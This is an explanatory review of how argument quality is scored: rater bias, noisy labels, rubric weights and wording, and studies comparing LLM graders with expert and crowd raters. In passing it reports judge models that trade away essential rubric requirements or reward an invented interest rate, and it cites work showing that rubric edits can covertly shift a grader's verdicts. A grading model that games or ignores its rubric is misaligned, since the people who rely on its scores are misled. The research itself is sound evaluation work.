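Everyday arguments are harder to judge. If an argument's premises would establish its conclusion, then good evidence against the conclusion is also evidence that at least one premise is false, and someone with such evidence is right to lower the score for acceptability. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues make a similar point, citing a model by Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford in which a rational person's prior beliefs affect how good an argument seems. Taber and Lodge have some sympathy with this view, but point out that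 someone who interprets all new evidence to fit old beliefs can no longer learn from it.

This defence works less well for Edwards and Smith's students, who only had to judge whether the conclusion followed. But how strongly a small risk of executing innocent people supports abolition depends on how one weighs an innocent life against whatever good one thinks the death penalty does. Two students could reason equally carefully and give that argument a 3 and a 6. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the gap came from unfairness to the other side and how much from such differences in values. The reordered arguments look more like a case of plain unfairness, because both versions offered the same considerations.

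### Who the raters were

If beliefs affect scores, anyone using a corpus needs to know what its raters believed. Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 datasets from 98 papers published up to August 2024. People rated 85 of the datasets at least partly by hand, while the rest took their scores automatically from existing online material. For 45 datasets, the reviewers found no information about the raters. Education was the most commonly reported attribute (25 datasets), followed by age (18), native language (14) and gender (11). Five datasets recorded the raters' stance on the issues, and only three recorded their political views.

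More than half of the hand-rated datasets used students and researchers as raters, mostly from computer science or computational linguistics. Only five teams of dataset creators chose raters to balance a characteristic such as gender or ideology. Of the 103 datasets, 89 are in English. For nearly all the datasets, nobody can check whether liberals and conservatives scored the same arguments differently, though none of this proves that the scores are slanted.

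Romberg and colleagues consider 14 of the 24 datasets with individual ratings useful for studying differences between raters. Their pilot analysis used 304 of the Dagstuhl arguments, scored by experts, students and crowd workers, and 538 texts in GAQCorpus, scored by experts and crowd workers. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha within each group and after pooling.

| Raters | Dagstuhl, cogency | Dagstuhl, overall | GAQCorpus, cogency | GAQCorpus, overall |
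|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Students | 0.23 | 0.23 | – | – |
| Crowd workers | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Experts and students | 0.11 | 0.13 | – | – |
| Experts and crowd workers | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| All three groups | 0.08 | 0.12 | – | – |

The students' alphas are well below the 0.38 and 0.41 reported earlier because this analysis includes every student, not just the three who agreed best on each argument. Pooling experts with students gives a lower alpha than either group has alone, so the two groups differ systematically from each other, in addition to the disagreement within each group. In GAQCorpus, pooling has little effect on alpha for cogency, and most of the disagreement is within the groups.

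Romberg and colleagues then tested how well a model that had perfectly learned one group's average scores would predict another group's. On the Dagstuhl arguments' three-point scale, a perfect copy of the students would miss the experts' average for overall quality by 0.69 points, and a perfect copy of the crowd would miss it by 0.43. Those are large errors, given that Wachsmuth and Werner's baseline, which gave every argument the same mean score, missed the experts by 0.45. Part of the gap may arise because some groups score more generously than others, which would not affect how they rank the arguments. But the students' and experts' averages also showed almost no relationship, so a model trained on one group would be nearly useless for predicting the other.

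### What averaging does to a minority

Suppose ten people rate the local sufficiency of letters that favour lower speed limits. Seven of them care a lot about journey times and give every letter a 1. The other three care more about safety and give every letter a 3. The average is 1.6. Ten undecided raters would produce the same average if six of them chose 2 and four chose 1. If a researcher publishes only the average, readers can't tell a firm split from general uncertainty.

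A majority vote would give every letter a 1, and the minority's view would disappear. Giving more weight to raters who agree with others, as IBM did, would also push the score toward 1. Hiring a thousand more raters from the same town wouldn't help, because their average would only settle closer to 1.6. Unlike careless raters, the three in the minority agree with one another and would give the same scores next week, but only the individual ratings show this.

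### The ceiling that noisy labels set

Even when disagreement really is noise, it limits how well any grader can appear to do. Suppose that each label X is the sum of T, the score that an unlimited number of such raters would average, and a random error E that is unrelated to T:

X = T + E

The reliability of the labels is the share of their variance that comes from T. A perfect grader would return T every time. Because E is unrelated to T, the covariance between T and X is just the variance of T, so the grader's correlation with the labels is

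var(T) / (sd(T) × sd(X)) = sd(T) / sd(X) = √reliability

If a single rater's reliability is 0.4, the average of three raters' scores has a reliability of 3 × 0.4 / (1 + 2 × 0.4), or about 0.67, by the Spearman–Brown formula. A perfect grader's expected correlation with that average is the square root of its reliability, about 0.82. For IBM's corpus, where the estimated reliability of ten raters was 0.58, the expected correlation would be about 0.76.

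If the labels come from three such raters, a second panel of three equally good raters would be expected to correlate with the first at only 0.67. A grader that correlates with the labels at 0.75 would therefore predict them better than the second panel, even though 0.75 might look mediocre.

The calculation holds only if the raters' errors are independent. If the raters share a bias, the reliability formula counts the resulting errors as part of T. Let B be a shared bias, such as a dislike of letters whose proposals would slow drivers down. Suppose 30% of the variance in one rater's scores comes from the quality we want to measure, 10% from B and 60% from independent error, and the three are unrelated. A single rater's reliability is again 0.4, and the apparent ceiling for three raters is again 0.82.

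Suppose the variance in one rater's scores consists of 30 units from argument quality, 10 from a bias all the raters share, and 60 from independent error. Averaging three raters cuts the independent error to 20 but leaves the other two unchanged. A grader that measured quality perfectly would then correlate with the averaged labels at √(30/60), or 0.71, while one that reproduced both the quality and the bias would reach √(40/60), or 0.82. The biased grader would still correlate better however many raters were added. With unlimited raters, its correlation would be 1 and the unbiased grader's would be 0.87.

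A developer who chose between these two graders by their agreement with the labels would pick the biased one. The developer could detect the bias by collecting labels from people with different views, or by testing the graders on matched arguments for opposite conclusions, but not by collecting labels from more people like the original raters.

### One score or several

Romberg and colleagues argue that the field should stop treating a single averaged score as the truth and adopt a "perspectivist" approach, which keeps each rater's judgement and trains models to predict the range of judgements. For the speed-limit letters, such a model might predict that 70% of raters would give a 1 and 30% a 3. It could also predict scores for particular groups or individuals. Romberg and colleagues think this would be fairer to minorities and would hold up better as societies change, since a minority may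 later become the majority.

The main objection is that some raters are wrong. Someone who overlooks a contradiction has made an error rather than offered a perspective, and a model that accurately predicts each side's preference for its own reordered argument would preserve an error that raters should be trying to avoid. Romberg and colleagues accept that their pilot doesn't separate errors from legitimate differences, but they see the low agreement among the Dagstuhl experts, who had helped devise the taxonomy, as strong evidence of subjectivity. Vague definitions could also produce low agreement, even among the people who wrote them.

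A perspectivist can reply that finding the errors also requires individual ratings. If three raters miss a contradiction, a researcher can show it to them and see whether they change their scores, which is impossible if only the average was kept. Keeping the individual ratings therefore helps both camps, since anyone who wants a single score can still calculate it from them.

A harder objection to answer is that modelling groups requires many raters per argument and personal details about each, including political views that people may not want to share. With few raters per group, a model may also generalise the habits of two or three individuals to everyone in their group.

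The right choice probably depends on the quality being scored. Effectiveness depends on the audience, so it makes sense to score it separately for each one. Whether an argument contradicts itself usually has a right answer, and a few careful experts are more likely to find it than a varied group of raters. Local sufficiency falls between the two when an argument is about what to do. Raters can be right or wrong about whether evidence is missing, but not about how much safety should count against journey times. A newspaper choosing one comment for the top of the page would still have to combine the groups' scores, and the weights it chose would decide whose judgement counted most.

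## How the rubric, and whoever writes it, shapes the score

Weights matter within one rater's scores as well as between groups of raters. Whoever writes a rubric has to decide which qualities count, how to define each one, what scale to use, how much weight each quality gets and how to combine the sub-scores. Different choices can lead to opposite rankings of the same arguments, even if every grader follows the instructions perfectly.

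### Which qualities count, and how the rubric defines them

The qualities chosen for a rubric can rule out a grade before anyone reads the text. *ArguAgent* (2026) describes a classroom tool whose rubric reserves its top level for arguments that also address counterarguments. The letter about speed limits could never reach that level, however good its evidence about crashes, because the writer ignores journey times. *MAGIC* (2025) describes a grader for essays in the GRE, an American test for applicants to graduate school. Its prompt includes the rule that length matters and that a well-developed essay has at least three or four paragraphs. That may be reasonable for an exam, but a newspaper that used the same prompt would favour people who write long comments.

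*Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues, 2024) lists this diversity of notions of quality among the main obstacles to progress, and proposes systematically instructing models with theories of argument. Theory narrows the range of notions, but someone still has to choose which to use.

Even a well-chosen criterion, such as "the premises are sufficient", leaves a lot to interpretation. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) tried to remove the interpretation by having language models translate each criterion, including cogency, into a short computer program. On pairs of arguments from the Dagstuhl corpus, the best set of programs picked the preferred argument 91% of the time. A mid-sized language model that applied one-sentence definitions reached 76%, and GPT-5.5 reached 90% without a rubric.

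Such programs can check readability, negation or the presence of particular words, but they can't follow a line of reasoning. They probably succeed because surface features correlate with quality in this corpus, as length did in Wachsmuth and Werner's study. Dhole and colleagues warn that writers could learn to trigger the checks without improving their arguments, and that the models may have memorised some of the data.

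A definition can also have less effect than its author expects. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for grading answers to health questions, without changing the answers. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 17% of cases for answers from one model and 32% for answers from another. The judge was a small, older model, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria, so current graders would presumably do much better. Still, anyone who relies on a rubric could run this test with little effort.

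Separate criteria may not produce separate measurements either. Human raters who like one aspect of an essay tend to mark up the rest, which psychologists call the halo effect. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for a similar effect in 25 small models scoring English exams. They found a direction in each model's internal activity associated with each quality, such as good grammar or good vocabulary, and then pushed the activity along one direction at a time. When an answer had damaged grammar, pushing along the grammar direction moved the score only about 2% more than pushing along the direction for another quality. These models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the result may not carry over to chatbots. If it does, a rubric with six criteria may yield little more information than a rubric with one, and its weights will hardly matter.

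### The scale

Changing the grading scale can change how well a model agrees with people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 and found that people and models agreed most closely on 0–5 and least on 0–10.

A scale also doesn't determine how strict a grader is. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, scored argumentative essays in several ways under the same rubric. When they asked GPT-4o only for an overall score, its agreement with human scores was 0.44 on quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily. Agreement rose to 0.71 when they had a model turn the rubric into a fixed checklist, required evidence from the essay for each judgement, and used 200 human-scored essays to map the results onto the human scale.

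The mapping explains only part of this gain. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, mapping the simple overall scores onto the human scale raised agreement from 0.46 to 0.54, while the full procedure again reached 0.71. But the mapping also builds in the strictness of whoever scored those 200 essays, so they too help set the rubric in a small way.

### Weights, and how the sub-scores combine

Suppose argument A scores 3 for acceptability, 3 for relevance and 1 for sufficiency, and argument B scores 2 for all three. A might draw a sweeping conclusion from one true and relevant example, while B is passable on every criterion.

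| Rule | A (3, 3, 1) | B (2, 2, 2) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2.33 | 2.0 | A |
| Sufficiency 0.6, the others 0.2 each | 1.8 | 2.0 | B |
| The lowest score decides | 1 | 2 | B |

If sufficiency has weight w and the other two criteria share the rest, A's score is 3(1 − w) + w, or 3 − 2w, while B's is always 2. A wins when w is below 0.5 and B wins when it is above, even though each argument's ratings on the three criteria stay the same.

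The lowest-score rule fits the definition of cogency best, because a cogent argument must pass all three tests. Any weighted average lets high scores on two tests make up for failing the third. Giving sufficiency a weight of 0.6 happens to put B ahead of A, but it would also give 2.6 to an argument with unbelievable premises and scores of 1, 3 and 3, putting it well ahead of B.

When the scores are multiplied, one low score drags down the whole product, but the winner depends on how the scale is numbered. With steps numbered 1 to 3, A gets 3 × 3 × 1 = 9 and B gets 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If the same steps are numbered 0 to 2, A gets 2 × 2 × 0 = 0 and B wins with 1 × 1 × 1 = 1.

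The lowest-score rule can't distinguish A from an argument that scores 1 on everything. It also lets a single sub-score decide the grade, and that will often be sufficiency, on which the Dagstuhl experts agreed poorly. If a second rater gave A a 2 for sufficiency, A would tie with B under the lowest-score rule and beat it by 2.4 to 2.0 under the unequal weights. For ranking comments, a sensible version of the rule would compare lowest scores first and use the average to break ties.

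A model might not follow the rule it has been given. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, found that judges often traded off essential requirements against other criteria. In one case the rubric required a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. The judge noted that both texts failed this requirement, then chose the one that met four of the rubric's five items. It is safer to score each criterion separately and combine the scores outside the model. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source framework, makes this easy by sending the model a separate request for each criterion.

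### What the rubric leaves out

*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out that an evaluator cannot apply a criterion missing from its rubric. If a newspaper scores letters only on the three tests of cogency, a letter that insults the town's cyclists can still get full marks. Omissions like this are hard to spot because they don't show up in the scores.

Some qualities are also nearly impossible to score from a text. Romberg and colleagues found that none of their 103 datasets covered equality, meaning that everyone has the same opportunity to take part. To measure equality in a public consultation, for example, a ministry would have to know who could have replied but didn't. The replies could score very well for argument even if nearly all of them came from retired homeowners.

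### The dispute over good public reasoning

Political theorists have argued for decades about which qualities a rubric for public debate should include. The best-known rubric is the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003 for scoring parliamentary debates. It gives higher scores to speakers who justify their demands, treat others with respect and refer to the common good. These norms come largely from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people should settle public questions by exchanging reasons as equals.

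Iris Marion Young objected in the 1990s that such norms are less neutral than they look. She thought they favour calm, general and formal speech, which is how educated and privileged people have learned to talk, and count against people who speak with more emotion or from their own experience. She was also wary of appeals to the common good, because the people with the most influence tend to define it. Young wanted theorists to value greeting, rhetoric and storytelling alongside argument. Lynn Sanders argued in "Against Deliberation" (1997) that some people are more likely than others to get a hearing, however good their reasons are. She proposed giving more room to testimony, in which people tell their own stories without having to seek common ground.

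Suppose a mother writes to the paper about the afternoon a car hit her son outside their house. A grader looking for general reasons might give her letter a low score, but it can earn some credit under the three tests of cogency. Her premise is acceptable because she was there, and one case is enough to show that the street can be dangerous, though not that the whole town needs a lower speed limit. Part of the critics' complaint is therefore about graders who assume that every speaker is trying to prove a general claim. The rest is about tone and style, which no definition of sufficiency will settle.

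Seyla Benhabib, defending the older norms, argued that greeting, rhetoric and storytelling belong in everyday conversation but can't be the language of public institutions, because laws need reasons that everyone can examine. Defenders also argue that a duty to give reasons protects the weak, since it applies to the powerful as well. They add that storytelling isn't neutral, because some people are much better at it than others, and that a moving story can mislead. John Dryzek took a middle position, accepting stories and rhetoric as long as they don't coerce anyone and they connect the speaker's case to something more general.

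Dryzek's position seems the most useful for someone writing a rubric, because a grader can check whether the writer makes that connection. Many researchers now score both kinds of quality. Romberg and colleagues use seven norms, including rationality, civility and "alternative forms of communication", such as storytelling.

The choice of norms affects who scores well. Frey, Bhattacharya, Wiedemann and Puschmann (2026) had a language model score 64,223 German comments on X about climate change for both kinds of quality. Public speakers were mostly civil, rational, constructive and oriented to the common good. Other users engaged more with one another and showed more humour and negative emotion, but were also uncivil more often. A rubric with only the older norms would rank the public speakers higher, and one that also rewarded engagement and emotion would narrow or reverse the gap. This fits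 the critics' claim that the older norms favour practised speakers, although Young and Sanders were not defending incivility.

### What happens when the wording changes

Whoever writes the rubric also chooses how detailed to make it. Xu, Lindholm and colleagues (2026), in *LP-Eval*, tested the effect of this choice on 100 statements of law that language models had drawn from decisions of the EU's Court of Justice. Their rubric asks the grader to check that the statement has its required parts, then rate qualities such as conciseness and fidelity to the source, and only then give an overall score. When an open model from OpenAI followed these steps, its agreement with two legal experts was 0.91 and 0.93. When it gave the overall score directly, agreement fell to 0.85. Agreement between the two experts was 0.94.

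The improvement is real but is weak evidence about grading arguments, because the texts were statements of what the law is, with no premises to weigh. The experts also gave most of them high marks, so a grader could often agree with the experts without telling better statements from worse ones. Two other models gave every statement the top mark. The experts found statements drawn from famous older cases better than those from recent ones, a difference the OpenAI model missed.

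A more detailed rubric doesn't always make scores more accurate. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2025) tested four models with a full rubric, a simplified one and none. Three scored essays about as accurately with the simplified rubric as with the full one, while the fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did worse as the rubric became more detailed. All four models are now old, so the result is mainly a reason to test a long rubric against a short one.

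Small changes of wording can change the score even when nobody means to change the standard. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models five versions of the same instructions. Repeated runs with the same wording had a kappa of 0.89. Across the five wordings, average kappa was 0.69 for whether an answer was faithful to its evidence and only 0.26 for the overall quality of a dialogue. In some tests, changing the wording reversed which of two systems ranked higher. Human raters were less sensitive in an earlier experiment that the paper cites, where rewording the guidelines lowered their kappa from 0.81 to 0.72.

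Some of those rewordings may have changed the standard. In one version the response must be "understandable", and in another it must be "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense paragraph could be understandable without being easy to comprehend. Human checkers rated the pairs of instructions 76 out of 100 for equivalence, which leaves room for differences like this one. A grader may therefore apply different standards to two phrases that the rubric's writer considers synonyms.

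Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured the effect of wording more carefully, by subtracting how often each model disagreed with itself when the prompt stayed the same. Across 25 models, rewording the prompt cut the share of matching verdicts by 18 percentage points for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, about 6 points for judging whether a statement was true, and 3 to 5 points for choosing the better of two texts. Newer models were not always more consistent. On the coherence ratings, the drop was 6 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 18 for Claude Opus 4.7.

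Argument grades are probably among the more sensitive to wording, because scoring sufficiency from 1 to 3 is more like rating coherence than checking a fact. Subasic and colleagues found that averaging over several wordings helps.

### Rubrics written by models

Writing a good rubric takes expert time, so developers increasingly ask models to do it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,147 pairs of answers to all kinds of requests. GPT-5.1 picked the answer people preferred in 55% of pairs when it used its own rubric and in 83% when it used one written by people. The gap ranged from 22 to 28 points across the seven models in this comparison, and having the models write more rubrics for each request did not close it. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pairs, because the researchers chose pairs in which the worse answer was often longer or looked more polished.

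The model-written rubrics often contained sensible items but missed the point of the request. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric gave credit for asking for the rate. The model's rubric gave credit for correct arithmetic instead, so the judge preferred an answer that made up a 3% rate. *RubricRAG* (2026) likewise found that model-written rubrics captured some of the general intent of expert-written ones but lacked their detailed criteria.

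Newer models still have this problem, at least for medical advice. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had three models, including Claude Opus 5, write rubrics for 105 health questions that already had expert rubrics. The researchers then edited answers to satisfy every item in a model's rubric and rescored them with the experts' rubric. With Opus 5's rubrics, the edited answers passed only 11% of the expert items they had previously failed, and the other two models' rubrics produced no clear gain. When the researchers edited answers to fail the models' rubrics, the answers failed 55% to 70% of the expert items they had previously passed.

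If the same is true of arguments, a model-written rubric could help a newspaper filter out bad letters but would be a poor guide for choosing between decent ones. The model's training would also determine which qualities the letters were judged on, and the editor might never notice that a choice had been made.

### Telling a standard from a preference for one side

Every rubric favours some arguments over others, so having a standard is not in itself a fault. The standard is legitimate if whoever set the rubric would apply it no matter which side it helped. If they chose it, or apply it, because of the side it helps, it hides a preference. Average scores can't show which is the case, because one side may have offered worse arguments, and a slanted rubric could hide that by making the averages equal.

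Suppose a newspaper's rubric requires stronger evidence from anyone who proposes a change. Letters for lowering the speed limit from 50 to 30 will score below equally well-supported letters for keeping it at 50. A stance-swap test, which gives a grader matched arguments for opposite conclusions, would detect this gap but not explain it. The editor might say that change is risky and that those who want it should carry the burden of proof. We can check this explanation by applying the rubric in a town where the limit is already 30 and some residents want to raise it to 50. The explanation holds up if their letters lose marks too; otherwise, the rubric favours higher speed limits.

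A stance-swap test would miss other slants. A rule that only published statistics count as sufficient evidence treats two matched letters alike, but it helps whichever side can pay for research. Such a rule is easier to trust if the person who set it can defend it without mentioning who wins, keeps it on issues where their opponents have the statistics, and added it before seeing the scores. It would also help if people on both sides had accepted the rubric before they knew the results.

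*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) shows that edits to a rubric can leave a grader's results on a standard benchmark intact while shifting its verdicts on other material. The tests therefore have to use the issues the grader will work on. Outsiders with access to the grader can run stance-swap tests, but they also need the rubric's earlier drafts to find out when and why a rule was added.

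## How model scores compare with expert ratings on cogency, relevance and sufficiency

To check whether a model applies a rubric as careful people would, researchers have it score arguments that people have already scored. The result can depend on who those people were. On the Dagstuhl arguments, the agreement between crowd workers' average scores for local sufficiency and the experts' scores was only 0.18, so a model could match one group well and the other badly.

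### Setting up a model grader

A request to a model grader usually contains the argument, a definition of the quality being graded and a scale. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues tested two models on the Dagstuhl arguments, asking about one quality at a time. Each request gave the issue (such as "Is TV better than books?"), the writer's side, the argument and a definition. The model answered 3 for high, 2 for medium, 1 for low or a question mark for "cannot judge". The request has to include the issue and the side because writers often leave their conclusion unstated, and a grader needs to know the conclusion to judge whether the premises support it.

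Some developers also describe each score on the scale. The prompt in *Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication* (2025) defines a score of 1 as a decent, fairly clear argument with at least two premises, and a score of 2 as a clear and well-defended one. These descriptions leave less to the model's interpretation, although the number of premises an argument needs depends on its conclusion.

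The developer can include a few arguments with their correct scores in the prompt (few-shot prompting) or give no examples (zero-shot prompting). Examples show the model how strict to be, but they also pass on the views of whoever scored them. The developer can also ask for an explanation. Models produce text in order, so the explanation can affect the score only if it comes first. Many recent models write out some reasoning before they answer, even when not asked to.

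The last choice is how to handle randomness. The temperature setting controls how much a model's answers vary, and many researchers also run each request several times and take the majority answer. If a model gives its usual score on 80% of runs, a majority of three runs will give that score about 90% of the time, since 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. Voting makes scores more repeatable but not more valid, because if the usual score is wrong, the grader will be wrong more often.

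A newspaper that scored each letter separately for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, with three runs of each, would send nine requests per letter. Collecting nine ratings per letter from people would be slow and expensive, but a model can produce them cheaply.

### GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 against three experts

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues' study from early 2024 is now mainly of historical interest because its two models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, are several generations old. It still seems to be the fullest published comparison of model and expert ratings on the taxonomy's separate qualities. The researchers left out the newer GPT-4 because of its cost. They tried two small versions of Meta's Llama 2, but one didn't follow the instructions and the other's scores looked random.

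The researchers used 304 of the 320 Dagstuhl arguments, leaving out 16 texts that the experts had not considered arguments. Each model scored all fifteen qualities at least three times, at a low temperature. Some prompts used the experts' definitions and others used the simpler wording written for the students. The researchers tried both kinds with and without a request for an explanation.

Both models scored quite consistently when given the same prompt again. Alpha between a model's runs ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across all qualities, compared with 0.40 among the three experts. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues conclude that models score more consistently than people. But they compared one model answering the same question three times with three people answering it once each. The equivalent test for people would be to have one expert score the same arguments again some weeks later, and alpha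 between that expert's two sets of scores would presumably be well above 0.40 too.

The researchers compared the models with the experts only on arguments that all three experts had given the same score. The table shows alpha between each model and those unanimous scores when the prompt included the experts' definitions.

| Quality | Unanimous arguments | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, explaining | PaLM 2 | PaLM 2, explaining |
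|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 122 | −0.12 | −0.15 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Local acceptability | 82 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Local relevance | 99 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Local sufficiency | 113 | −0.33 | −0.40 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Global sufficiency | 136 | −0.31 | −0.27 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Overall quality | 134 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Both models did moderately well on acceptability and relevance. With all four kinds of prompt, GPT-3.5's scores for local sufficiency disagreed with the experts' scores more than chance would predict. PaLM 2 did better, especially when it explained its scores.

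PaLM 2's results also show that repeatability is a poor guide to the quality of scores. When the model gave only a score for local sufficiency, its runs agreed almost perfectly with each other (0.97), but its agreement with the experts was only 0.23. When it also had to give an explanation, agreement between runs fell to 0.63 and agreement with the experts rose to 0.47. On global sufficiency, explanations lowered agreement between runs from 0.96 to 0.47 and raised agreement with the experts from 0.12 to 0.46. Explanations had no similar effect on GPT-3.5, so these results don't show that they help models in general.

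With explanations, PaLM 2's agreement with the experts was at least 0.47 on acceptability, relevance and sufficiency but, oddly, only 0.13 on cogency, which is supposed to consist of those three. The model may have applied a different definition of cogency or combined the parts poorly. Either way, computing cogency from the three sub-scores might have worked better than asking for it directly.

PaLM 2 gave no score in about 23% of cases, compared with only about 1% for GPT-3.5. PaLM 2's missing scores were mostly due to Google's content policies, and were common when an argument was offensive or dealt with a graphic topic such as pornography. This could make the model unsuitable for grading replies to a public consultation on a pornography law, for example.

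### Why the unanimous cases can mislead

Using only unanimous cases makes sense because a model can't match every expert when they disagree, and its apparent accuracy then depends partly on noise in the labels. But the restriction leaves out most of the arguments, because the experts were unanimous on only 33% of them for local relevance and 37% for local sufficiency. The results don't measure how the models did on the rest, which include the arguments that experts find hardest.

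The restriction also means that PaLM 2's 0.47 on local sufficiency can't be compared with the 0.27 that the experts reached among themselves. The 0.27 covers all the arguments, while PaLM 2 was scored only on the unanimous ones, where the experts' own alpha is 1 by construction. Scores for different qualities aren't directly comparable either, because the 99 arguments that were unanimous for relevance are not the same set as the 113 for sufficiency.

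Some of the unanimity is probably also due to chance. Three people scoring at random on a three-point scale would all agree on one argument in nine, or about 34 of the 304.

It's unclear whether restricting the comparison to arguments the experts rated unanimously inflates the models' agreement with them. Clear cases should be easier to rate. But if the experts gave nearly all of these arguments the same low score, there would be little variation for a model to match, and a small difference in strictness could push alpha below zero.

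Krippendorff's alpha can be negative even when a model ranks arguments in the same order as experts. Suppose experts give 80 arguments a 1 and 20 a 2, and a model scores every argument one point higher. If we treat the scale as having equal steps, the observed disagreement Dₒ is 1. The 200 scores together include eighty 1s, a hundred 2s and twenty 3s, so the disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ, is about 0.824. Alpha is then 1 − 1 / 0.824, or about −0.21.

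GPT-3.5's negative figures could therefore mean that it judged sufficiency backwards, or only that it was too lenient. There is some evidence for leniency. When given the experts' definitions, it gave mostly medium scores, while human scores were spread almost evenly over low, medium and high. It also agreed better with the students, who gave high scores more often than the experts did. Alpha for local sufficiency was 0.25 against the students' unanimous scores and −0.33 against the experts'. These two alphas were calculated on different arguments, so the comparison is not conclusive.

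A newspaper can use a lenient grader to rank letters, but not to choose which ones to publish by a fixed cut-off score. A rank correlation would help to distinguish leniency from poor judgement, and someone could still calculate it because Mirzakhmedova and colleagues released their data.

### Adding a model to a panel of experts

Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also suggest using models to supplement human raters. They added PaLM 2's runs to the three experts' scores one at a time and recalculated alpha for the whole group. Alpha was 0.40 for the experts alone, 0.37 with one run added, 0.40 with two, 0.44 with three and 0.50 with five. They take the rise as a sign that the model is a valuable addition to the panel.

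The first step, adding a single model run to the three experts, is the informative one. It adds three model-expert pairs to the three pairs of experts. A group's alpha is close to the average over its pairs, so if the expert pairs average 0.40 and all six pairs average 0.37, the model's pairs must average about 0.34. PaLM 2 therefore agreed with the experts somewhat less than they agreed with each other, which is a respectable result for a 2023 model.

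The later runs almost entirely repeat the earlier scores. With five runs, ten of the 28 pairs compare PaLM 2 with itself, and their alpha is close to 1. These pairs raise the average regardless of how good the model's scores are.

Repeated runs of a model can raise a group's alpha even if the model's scores have no relation to the experts'. If such a model gave exactly the same scores on every run, adding one run would lower the group's alpha from 0.40 to about 0.20. Five runs would bring it back to 0.40, and ten would raise it to about 0.59, although the experts' scores would not have changed and the runs would add no information about the arguments. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that repeated runs can stand in for different raters.

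Adding one run of GPT-3.5 ratings to the experts' ratings lowered alpha to 0.32, and adding five runs brought it back only to 0.37. Adding a single run, or replacing one expert with the model, is a better way to test whether a model would make a good extra rater.

### Twelve open models against a crowd

Ocampo and colleagues tested more models, but compared them with crowd workers. They gave 12 open-weight models, with 7 billion to 104 billion parameters, all 13,952 argument pairs in Webis-ArgQuality-20. For each pair, the model was asked which argument was better in logic, rhetoric or usefulness in a debate, and answered "A", "B" or "Tie". The researchers took the majority answer from three runs and used a Bradley–Terry model to turn the answers into a ranking.

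The best result came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model given three example pairs per topic. Averaged over the three qualities, the correlation between its ranking and the crowd's was 0.33 by Kendall's tau and 0.48 by Spearman's rho. Tau is usually lower than rho on the same data. The figures for logic alone were almost identical.

The model did much less well on individual pairs. It matched the crowd worker's answer 53% of the time, compared with 47% for always answering "A" and 36% for answering at random. The ranking is more accurate than the individual judgments because each argument appears in about 22 comparisons, so many errors cancel out. A newspaper using such a model to choose between two letters could expect frequent errors, but comparing each letter with twenty others would produce a somewhat informative ranking.

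Ocampo and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.49 for this model and call it moderate. Ordinary kappa is about 0 for a grader that answers at random or always answers "A". In the same column as the 0.49, random answers get 0.29 and always answering "A" gets 0.41 to 0.44, so these numbers aren't comparable with ordinary kappas. For logic, the published label shares allow a rough estimate of ordinary kappa. The crowd chose "A" in about 48% of pairs and "B" in about 40%. If the model used the three answers in the same proportions, chance agreement would be about 41%, and ordinary kappa would be (0.53 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.2.

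The kappa column can be misleading. Two of the other models, Olmo2-7B and Mistral-22B, tended to answer "B", and their rankings had essentially no relation to the crowd's, yet their reported kappas were between 0.33 and 0.40.

When given no examples, the 7-billion-parameter Command-R model did as well as the 104-billion-parameter version (Spearman's rho was about 0.36 for both). Telling the models to think about acceptability, relevance and sufficiency before judging logic did not clearly improve the results. But this was hardly a fair test of reasoning, because the models had to answer with a single label and could not work through the three criteria in writing.

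It is hard to say how good a correlation of 0.48 is. Only one worker labeled each pair, so we can't estimate how high a correlation the labels allow. A second group of workers might not have matched the labels any better than the model did, or they might have matched them more closely.

The models agreed with each other more than with people. Rankings from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model correlated at about 0.64 with those from the best Llama model, but neither set correlated with the crowd's rankings above 0.48. *LLMs as annotators of argumentation* (Lindahl, 2025) similarly found that GPT-4o and Claude agreed with each other more than people agreed with each other about which passages in Swedish texts were arguments and what pattern of reasoning they used.

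If models agree with each other more than with human raters, it could be because they share habits that people lack, which would make one model a poor check on another. But two perfect graders would also agree with each other more than with noisy human labels, so we can't tell from agreement alone which explanation is right.

### Lawyers and safety researchers

More recent studies have compared newer models with people who have specialist training. These studies test whether a model can recognise a better argument, but they don't score relevance or sufficiency.

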